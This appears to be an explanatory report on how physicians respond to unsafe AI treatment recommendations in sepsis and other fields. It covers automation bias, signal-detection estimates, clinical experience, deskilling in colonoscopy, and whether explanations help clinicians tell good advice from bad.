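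Physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that physicians tried to work out why the AI had gone wrong. A simpler explanation is that they didn't need to, because they had examined the patient and chosen their own dose a few minutes earlier and could compare it with the AI's.

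If the physicians caught the errors by comparing the recommended dose with their own, the experiment helped them by showing the recommendation only after they had formed a view. A doctor who sees the recommendation first has no dose of their own to compare it with and would have to go back to the chart, which these physicians seldom did.

### What the rates mean for a thousand recommendations

In practice, unsafe recommendations should be much rarer than one in three. In the 2022 hazard analysis by Festor and colleagues, the original AI Clinician recommended a hazardous dose at about 2% of decision points.

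Suppose, then, that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that physicians respond as they did in the simulation.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe recommendations | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

Physicians reduce unsafe doses from 20 to about 3. To do so, they stop 301 recommendations, of which only 17, or about one in 18, are unsafe. Across the confidence intervals for the rates at which they stop unsafe and safe recommendations, physicians would stop between 15 and 18 of the unsafe ones and between about 206 and 363 of the safe ones.

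The harm from stopping 284 safe recommendations depends on what the patients get instead. Initial prescriptions in the simulation varied widely even though everyone had the same information, so many physicians who stopped a safe dose may have had another reasonable dose in mind. Some replacements would be worse. If the 301 replacement doses were hazardous as often as clinicians' own decisions in the 2022 analysis (2.2%), they would add between six and seven unsafe doses to the three that got through, for a total of about ten. That is half the number that would reach patients if no one checked the AI, but three times the number in the table. The estimate is crude because the patients whose advice physicians reject are not a random sample, but it shows that a stop rate alone is not enough to determine how many patients receive a dangerous dose.

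### Why the rates may not carry over to a ward

Physicians in the simulation met unsafe advice in a third of their cases. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

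The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But other laboratory work also suggests that rarity matters. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling examples missed a smaller share of targets as targets became more common. In one condition where 10% of examples were targets, the average participant missed 51.1% of them.

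A similar change could occur as physicians get used to a system that is nearly always safe. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of automation, summarises earlier research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, though less than its reliability justified. Physicians who came to rely more on the system would stop fewer safe recommendations, which is a gain, but also fewer unsafe ones.

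Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate the trade-off. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice by separating two things, people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general readiness to accept advice. The standard measure of the ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of safe advice that people accept, F is the share of unsafe advice they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The physicians in the simulation accepted 71% of the safe advice and 17% of the unsafe advice, so d′ = z(0.71) − z(0.17) = 0.55 − (−0.95) = 1.5.

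Suppose that, after months with a reliable system, physicians can tell safe from unsafe advice as well as before but stop only 5% of the safe recommendations. With H at 0.95, z(H) is 1.64. For d′ to stay at 1.5, z(F) must be 0.14, which means that they accept about 56% of unsafe recommendations. In every 1,000 recommendations, they would stop only 49 of the safe ones, but they would stop about nine of the 20 unsafe ones and let 11 through. The share of unsafe recommendations they stop could therefore fall from 83% to about 44% without any loss of skill, although no one has measured whether intensive-care physicians would change in this way.

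Physicians may also be more careful when they are told about a system's limits. The Imperial team told its participants that the AI had performed well on past data but that no one had yet tested it on new patients. In a visual classification task from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), some participants learned that an AI was wrong 20% of the time and others, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. On the samples where the AI's bad advice had an effect, the first group made errors 13% of the time in the first phase, compared with 20% for the second group and 29% for participants who received no information. A hospital that introduces a dosing system as an approved product, without mentioning its error rate, should probably expect less vigilance than the simulation found.

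The simulation also let physicians take as long as they wanted with each patient, and no other patient needed them meanwhile. The team allotted about seven minutes per patient, and the 19 physicians with usable eye recordings took 5.4 minutes on average. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the senior doctor with eleven other patients, whose main problem is lack of time.

Other features of the simulation make it hard to tell whether the rates would be higher or lower in practice. Intensive-care physicians usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the dose, so hourly doses were unfamiliar to them. In the simulation, they also made only one decision per patient and never saw how the patient responded. On a ward, a doctor who accepts an unsafe dose may notice its effect within the hour and correct it, but a series of doses that each look acceptable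 may also go unquestioned all night.

### Why plausible errors are harder to catch

Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses that most intensive-care doctors would call unsafe. In a pilot, doctors from the university's critical care research group agreed with 93% of the safety labels. Because the doses were extreme, the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice.

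Doctors can recognise a dose as wrong only if it falls outside the range they consider reasonable, and for sepsis that range is wide. The 19 physicians with eye recordings first chose fluid rates that differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 millilitres an hour. For vasopressor, the mean difference was 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

The unsafe vasopressor recommendations were far outside this range. Physicians' final doses differed from them by an average of 0.30, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the average difference was about the same for unsafe recommendations (155 millilitres an hour) as for safe ones (171). This suggests that physicians recognised most of the unsafe recommendations by the vasopressor dose, although averages over only a few patients can hide large differences between them.

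A smaller error would have been hard to distinguish from the ordinary disagreement between doctors. Suppose a policy recommends 100 millilitres of fluid an hour more than a patient should have. That excess is less than half the typical difference between one doctor's choice and the group's average, so doctors have no obvious reason to object. If they follow the recommendation for 24 hours, the patient receives 2.4 litres too much.

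Evidence from outside medicine supports the link between an error's size and the chance of catching it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right.

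An experiment in which the wrong treatment advice was plausible had much less encouraging results than the Imperial simulation. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online study from August 2019 in which 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time. The researchers made up these recommendations too, and attributed each to a different model so that clinicians would not judge its accuracy from earlier recommendations.

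Five experts in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). The wrong recommendations were drugs with the lowest rating, but psychiatrists prescribe these drugs every day. One was venlafaxine, for a patient whose high blood pressure had affected the heart. To see the problem, a clinician had to connect the drug with one line of the patient's history.

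Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, a statistically significant drop, while right ones raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. With right and wrong advice combined, the average was 0.356, almost the same as without advice. Always following the recommendation would have scored 0.667.

The clinicians relied on wrong advice enough to score worse and used right advice too little to score better. Their average confidence hardly changed, at 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, so they could not use it to tell when the advice was wrong. The scores measure agreement with a small panel rather than patients' recovery, and the low baseline suggests that ordinary prescribing differs a good deal from the panel's preferences. Those preferences cannot easily explain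 the drop after wrong advice, though, because the same panel scored every condition.

Clinicians who were "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug in 5% of cases, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The more familiar clinicians were also less accurate, so scepticism about the technology evidently did not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

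Some plausible errors escape notice because physicians would have made them anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a diagnostic study, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another 47 consultations, the software also reached a wrong diagnosis but physicians did not see it, and they still gave that diagnosis in 19 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like over-reliance may therefore be errors that physicians would have made without seeing the suggestion.

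Learned treatment policies are especially prone to sharing physicians' errors, because developers often keep them close to what clinicians have done before, as the AI Clinician's developers did. This restriction prevents some bizarre doses, which physicians would probably catch, but it doesn't remove the common bad habits that they are likely to miss.

Hospitals also cannot solve the problem by telling physicians to reject anything unusual, because a useful AI policy sometimes recommends something better than the usual treatment, and that looks unusual too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". How unusual a recommendation is, therefore, is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Physicians can still do better than accepting or rejecting everything. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, they overcame much of the poor advice they received in complex sepsis cases.

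### Whether physicians learn from outcomes

An error that physicians miss at first might still become apparent later, if patients do not respond as the software predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They ran two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors and had an average of 13 and 11 years of experience, respectively. The software predicted how well a patient would respond to a drug, and the physician chose the treatment.

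Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients with each label recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

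Physicians treated 89% of patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50 (70 minus 20). Their ratings averaged 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients.

The labels helped create the evidence that seemed to confirm them. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "low" patients would, because fewer of them got the drug. A physician who remembers only the recoveries will conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician has to compare treated "high" patients with treated "low" patients, which means keeping several counts in mind over 60 cases. The false label also does harm, because about five more "low" patients would have recovered if they had received the drug as often as the "high" patients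 did.

In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was 0 for both. A typical physician treated so many of the "high" patients that they saw about 16 recover after the drug and had only six or seven untreated ones for comparison.

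These results are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. The physicians had only the label and the outcomes to go on, and no one told them that the AI was unproven. Doctors learn to trust established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar. That reasoning justifies the physicians' treatment decisions better than their ratings, which were meant to report what they had seen. The experiments also had no comparison group with unlabelled patients or with labels from a human expert. The team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public using labels that were not attributed to an AI, so labels in general may be the cause.

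In other ways the task was easier than learning on a ward. The outcome appeared immediately, the physician had one drug to give or withhold, and all the patients had the same disease. The AI Clinician is designed to improve survival at 90 days. By then a patient has received many doses from several doctors, few of whom will learn how the patient fared. A hospital could look for a consistent error by pooling many patients' records, but it would have to compare patients who received similar treatment. Otherwise it would repeat the physicians' mistake on a larger scale.

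## Does clinical experience protect against wrong advice?

In the London simulation, physicians with less than five years of intensive-care experience stopped almost the same share of unsafe doses as their seniors. But experience can also mean skill at a specific task or knowledge of how AI systems behave, and a physician may have much of one kind and little of another. A cardiologist with thirty years in practice may rarely choose a vasopressor dose, and a young doctor who has studied machine learning may have little experience of working unsupervised.

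### Skill, years and knowledge of AI

Skill at a task gives physicians an answer of their own to compare with the software's. It should help them reject wrong advice, provided they work out that answer. A small invented model shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose a physician forms an independent judgement in a share c of cases, that this judgement is right in a share k of them, and that the physician otherwise accepts the recommendation. Wrong advice then gets through with probability

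P(misled) = 1 − c × k

A junior doctor who checks every recommendation (c = 1) but judges correctly only half the time (k = 0.5) lets through 50% of the wrong ones. A senior doctor who judges correctly 90% of the time but can check only half the recommendations lets through 55% (1 − 0.5 × 0.9). Skill can also cause under-reliance, because people who are usually right have good reason to prefer their own view, even when the software's is better.

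Physicians usually become more skilled with years of practice, but they also form habits, some of which become outdated, and their confidence may grow faster than their accuracy. Senior physicians in the London simulation asked for second opinions much less often than juniors, which gives colleagues fewer chances to catch their mistakes.

Physicians benefit most from knowing where a particular AI system tends to fail. General knowledge of AI may only make them more trusting or more sceptical of everything the software recommends.

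### Radiologists and other physicians reading X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether skill at a diagnostic task protects against wrong advice. They showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Everyone saw the same eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, six suggestions were accurate and two were not. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some participants were told that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

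Radiologists were more accurate overall than the other physicians, but inaccurate advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points compared with accurate advice, similar to the drop of about 38 points among the other physicians. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to either group. Since every case came with advice, the experiment does not show how many of these physicians would have erred without it.

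Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate. By this definition, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all the inaccurate advice they received. Each physician saw only two cases with inaccurate advice, too few to tell whether some doctors are gullible and others critical. The percentages imply that radiologists went wrong in 137 of 276 such cases, almost exactly half. If every radiologist had the same even chance of going wrong each time, then through luck alone about 34 of the 138 would go wrong twice and about 35 not at all, close to the actual 38 and 39.

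A hospital could not use such a short test to find the doctors who most need protection. The small number of cases may also explain why neither years in practice nor any other measured characteristic predicted susceptibility to wrong advice. But radiologists who had practiced longer were more accurate overall.

Inaccurate advice was especially damaging in two cases involving the areas behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where X-ray readers are known to miss abnormalities often. Even skilled people tend to miss certain things, and they are unlikely to reject wrong advice about them.

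Physicians' opinions of the advice didn't reliably predict whether they followed it. Radiologists rated advice as lower quality when told it came from an AI, but they followed it as often as when told it came from a colleague. Senior staff who say in a survey that they distrust a system may therefore still follow its wrong advice.

Less skilled physicians may gain more from correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 222 physicians from the same specialties received only correct advice, with or without marks on the image showing the abnormality. The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%, bringing them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could have been due to chance. The two gains are close, so this is weak evidence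 that the groups differ. Because no advice was wrong, the experiment cannot show whether the same marks would have made bad advice more persuasive.

### Mammograms and brain scans with planted errors

Dratsch and colleagues found a larger difference between experience levels in a mammography experiment published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

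| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When given a wrong suggestion, very experienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Moderate experience made hardly any difference. If treatment advice works the same way, a doctor with a few years of training may not be much safer than a beginner, even though their experience suggests they would be.

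The accuracy of the least and most experienced radiologists differed by only 2.6 percentage points when the suggestions were correct, but by 25.7 points when they were wrong. If a system were wrong in 2% of cases, the overall difference in accuracy would be 0.98 × 2.6 + 0.02 × 25.7, or about three points. A hospital that audited only overall accuracy would barely notice that its least experienced radiologists were far less protected against wrong suggestions.

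Experience gave fuller protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. Nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI, which in some cases marked an aneurysm that was not there. In those cases, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Nine people in three groups are too few to establish that very experienced readers are immune, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

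The two experiments may have had different results because they tested different kinds of error. A reader can look at a marked blood vessel and see that it is only an unusual branch. Choosing a rating on a scale requires finer judgement, which makes a wrong suggestion easier to accept. Sepsis dosing is probably more like the rating task, since physicians often disagree about the right dose.

Teng and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct or misleading AI explanations. The misleading ones lowered the students' accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly raise it. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, found a benefit for internal and emergency physicians, who already had enough medical knowledge to use a mark on an X-ray.

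### Training physicians about AI

If clinical skill protects only partly against wrong advice, training in AI might add protection. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians who had already taken such training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares the diagnoses of physicians who received some erroneous recommendations from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with those of physicians who received only error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 people took part, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

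Both groups had been trained, so this design can test whether trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it cannot measure how much the training helped. A lower score in the group given errors would show that training does not fully protect physicians, but untrained physicians might have scored even lower. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to receive it or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. They would need to include right advice because a course that only made physicians suspicious would lead them to accept fewer errors but also reject more good recommendations.

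The available evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI makes physicians more accurate, and it does not show that such knowledge helps them tell good advice from bad. In the 2023 X-ray experiment, physicians who rated their own knowledge of AI higher were more likely to diagnose correctly (odds ratio 1.34 for each point on the scale, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.77). Gaube and colleagues suggest that this may be because radiologists gave themselves higher ratings, but that can hardly be the main reason, since the analysis already adjusted for specialty. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so physicians who simply trusted AI more would also have scored higher. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which included wrong advice, the clinicians who knew machine learning best were more sceptical and less accurate.

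Training on the particular system seems more promising than a general course. Gaube and colleagues propose a "calibration phase", in which physicians work through test cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. For a sepsis policy, these could include patients with problems in several organ systems, because the model studied by Sivaraman and colleagues gave its worst advice for that group. Seeing the software fail with such patients teaches a doctor when to be careful, which a lecture on reinforcement learning would not. No one has yet shown that this method works for treatment advice, and its benefit would probably fade if an update changed where the policy fails.

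### A tool for somebody else

Physicians are also poor judges of who needs help. *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* (Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 emergency physicians at a busy Canadian teaching hospital. In triage, they assessed 12 to 15 patients an hour and decided how urgently each needed care. For the last hour of a shift, a researcher showed them a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses before they saw each patient.

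All 13 physicians made statements that fitted a theme the team called "Who benefits? Not me". They accepted that the system could be useful but found it hard to imagine making an error that it would correct. Most recommended it for less experienced colleagues, although five of the 13 had themselves been in practice for less than five years. But they had only an hour with the system, and many of its suggestions were implausible for the patients in front of them, so some of their reluctance was a reasonable judgement of the product.

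If physicians see a treatment policy in the same way, senior staff may ignore it and pass it on to juniors. Many senior staff would then miss good advice, and the system would be left to the group that was worst at spotting wrong advice in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. The physicians Sibbald and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether giving trainees a list of diagnoses would be good for them. Some thought it would reduce their mental load and teach them to think more broadly. Others called it spoon-feeding and wanted trainees to practise producing diagnoses by themselves.

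### Can routine use wear skill away?

Routine use of the software may also weaken the skill that helps experienced physicians catch its errors, if they stop practising the judgements it supplies. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen but does not recommend treatment.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at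 least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience, so if AI caused the drop, their experience did not protect them from it.

Several features of the study make that conclusion uncertain. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the part of the study period before the AI was introduced and 1,382 in the part after, including those that used AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The team adjusted for age and sex, but this cannot remove every difference between the groups. In the critical appraisal *Artificial Intelligence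 in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) also points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera out. Shorter inspections could have lowered the detection rate even if no doctor had lost skill.

With the AI switched on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before the AI arrived. The doctors may have become less skilled, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, while the AI helped as usual. The study cannot separate these explanations.

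The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 male doctors it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. At these rates, the five women accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

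Even if the AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. The team argues that time alone is unlikely to explain the change because experienced doctors' skills would not change much in so short a period. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if three months of AI use erased decades of skill. It is more plausible that doctors who are used to the AI's help look less carefully on days without it, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

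A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested the question more directly. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the team recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The team classed doctors who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study as inexperienced, and those who had done more as experienced.

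| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial is therefore evidence against a large loss of skill, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The comparison between countries is also imperfect because the two teams used different AI systems and counted different growths.

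A three-year study at one Japanese centre was more reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of earlier examinations continued to improve when working without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The study's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the centre had no beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

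Henry and East then questioned whether the detection rate was the right measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), they pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggested that the AI might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that unrecorded differences between the patients were a more likely cause. They also accepted that the studies of deskilling so far differ too much for a definite conclusion.

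The exchange matters for treatment advice because a hospital that tracks only one convenient measure could miss a change in what its doctors pay attention to. For example, a sepsis team might keep blood pressure on target as reliably as before but examine patients' lungs less often.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

If the software becomes unavailable, senior doctors can fall back on what they learned before it arrived, but trainees who have used it from their first day may have nothing to fall back on. This danger is separate from deskilling, and studies of experienced doctors cannot detect it. It is also hard to notice while the software is running, because beginners then perform well. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 58% in relative terms among beginners and by 36%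 among intermediate trainees. These figures measure how well trainees perform with AI, not how much they have learned.

The Norwegian trial gives a better indication because it also measured the doctors in a last phase, after the AI was removed. The inexperienced group found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, their performance without it was almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The raw rate of 36.3% in the last phase looks like a lasting gain mainly because three of the seven doctors, whose rates had been below average from the start, performed few examinations in that phase. The AI seems to have improved these doctors' detection only while they were using it.

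That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors' last phase took place on average about 17 months after their first, and doctors at this stage might have been expected to improve in that time through practice alone. Pedersen and colleagues therefore cannot show whether the AI held back some of that learning. Every doctor had also done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the trial did not include true beginners.

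Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied doctors who had learned with AI from the start. Three trainees in Poland trained with AI and three without it. The team examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about nine minutes withdrawing the colonoscope instead of eight. The team suggests that the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

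The study is encouraging, but it compares three trainee doctors with three others. The 6,000 examinations give a precise estimate of how the six differed, but little evidence about whether the AI caused the difference. One unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of it, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training.

Colonoscopy is also a favourable setting for learning because trainees can find out whether the AI was right. When it marks a spot, the trainee can immediately look and decide whether it is a growth, and a laboratory can later examine the tissue. Trainees can't check a recommended vasopressor dose this way, and if they always see the recommendation first, they don't practise choosing a dose themselves. To find out whether its trainees are learning to treat sepsis, a hospital would have to test them on simulated patients with the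 software switched off.

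## Do explanations make clinicians' decisions safer?

The main argument for explanations is that a trainee cannot tell whether a recommended vasopressor dose is right by looking at it, but might be able to check the reasons for it. If the software recommends the drug because of a low blood pressure reading, and the doctor sees that the cuff has slipped, the doctor can reject the dose. If the reasons fit the patient, the doctor can follow the advice with more confidence. In theory, explanations therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

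But Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a review of earlier studies, warns that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

### How to tell whether an explanation helps

As in the formula for d′, let H and F be the shares of right and wrong advice that physicians accept. Adding an explanation changes these shares by ΔH and ΔF. It helps physicians tell good advice from bad only if

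ΔH > ΔF

Suppose physicians without an explanation accept 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The value of d′ is 1.37 in both cases, so the explanation has made physicians more trusting without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

More trust may still be worth having. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, these physicians would accept 98 more safe doses and two more unsafe ones. That is a net benefit only if accepting the two unsafe doses does less harm than rejecting the 98 safe ones. But larger type on the screen might raise acceptance just as much, without making physicians any better at catching unsafe doses. To find out whether an explanation does more than persuade, researchers have to show people both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

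### What different explanations can reveal

*Feature importance* lists the measurements that contributed most to a recommendation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a simple version for the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 states. The software shows the five measurements on which the patient is closest to the average for their state. A doctor might notice that one of the five is a recording error. But the list explains only why the patient was put in that state, and would be the same whatever dose the policy recommended. It also leaves out the measurements on which the patient is least typical, which would be the best sign that the state is a poor match.

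In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method to explain insulin doses. It estimates how much, on average, adding a piece of information changes the model's predicted dose, and does the same for pairs of measurements that act together. Experts then supplied rules from clinical guidelines, which the team built into the explanations to make them agree with medical knowledge. This makes the explanations easier to accept, but it could also hide faults that a doctor needs to see, such as the model relying on something absurd. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and became more confident. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy hardly changed.

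The *value gap* is the difference between the action values of two doses. A doctor can see from a small gap that the choice is close, as it was between doses A and B in the earlier example. A large gap is less informative than it looks, because the software calculates it from the same estimates that produced the recommendation. If the policy overestimates the value of a rarely used dose, the screen will also show a large gap in that dose's favour.

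*Predicted outcomes* have the same weakness. A screen might show that a vasopressor would raise the chance of survival from 75% to 80%, but no doctor can verify that at the bedside. A doctor could more easily check a prediction of blood pressure in an hour's time, but only after the patient had received the drug, and a policy trained only on survival may not make such a prediction. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones in every condition, including the one without explanations, so they could evidently tell some of the good advice from the bad without predicted outcomes.

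*Similar past cases* give physicians something to examine for themselves. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested the idea with chest X-rays. The software retrieved images with the same label as its suggested diagnosis, and clinicians judged whether they resembled the patient's. Accuracy rose, especially among radiologists with little confidence in their own decision. Past sepsis patients would be harder to use this way because, while an X-ray of pneumonia shows what pneumonia looks like, the record of a patient who survived a dose does not show that the dose was right. A doctor could still see that the past patients were much younger than the current one, or that there were only six of them.

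*Generated text* is an explanation that a large language model writes in ordinary sentences. It can mention a fact the doctor has overlooked, such as a recent heart attack. But it can also fluently justify almost any dose, and its reasons may be unrelated to how the policy reached its recommendation.

### Explained doses in intensive care

The Imperial College group's 2023 paper, which describes the five-measurement list, also compared the AI Clinician's recommended doses with and without an explanation. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors read cases on a computer and chose each patient's fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. Each doctor saw some cases without help, some with the AI's doses, some with those doses and the list, and some with a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same clinical state.

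Adding an explanation did not increase the influence of the AI's advice. Doctors who saw only the AI's doses chose fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those chosen by doctors who had no help. With the explanation, the difference was 85. For vasopressors, it was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they may barely have read it. Several commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense.

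These averages do not quite settle whether the explanation passed the test, because an explanation that moved doctors towards good doses and away from bad ones could have effects that cancel out in an average. The doses came from the real policy, and the researchers had no agreed standard for which were right. Such cancelling is unlikely here, since the list shown as the explanation did not depend on the dose. In the group's later simulation, Nagendran and colleagues also found no significant increase in attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

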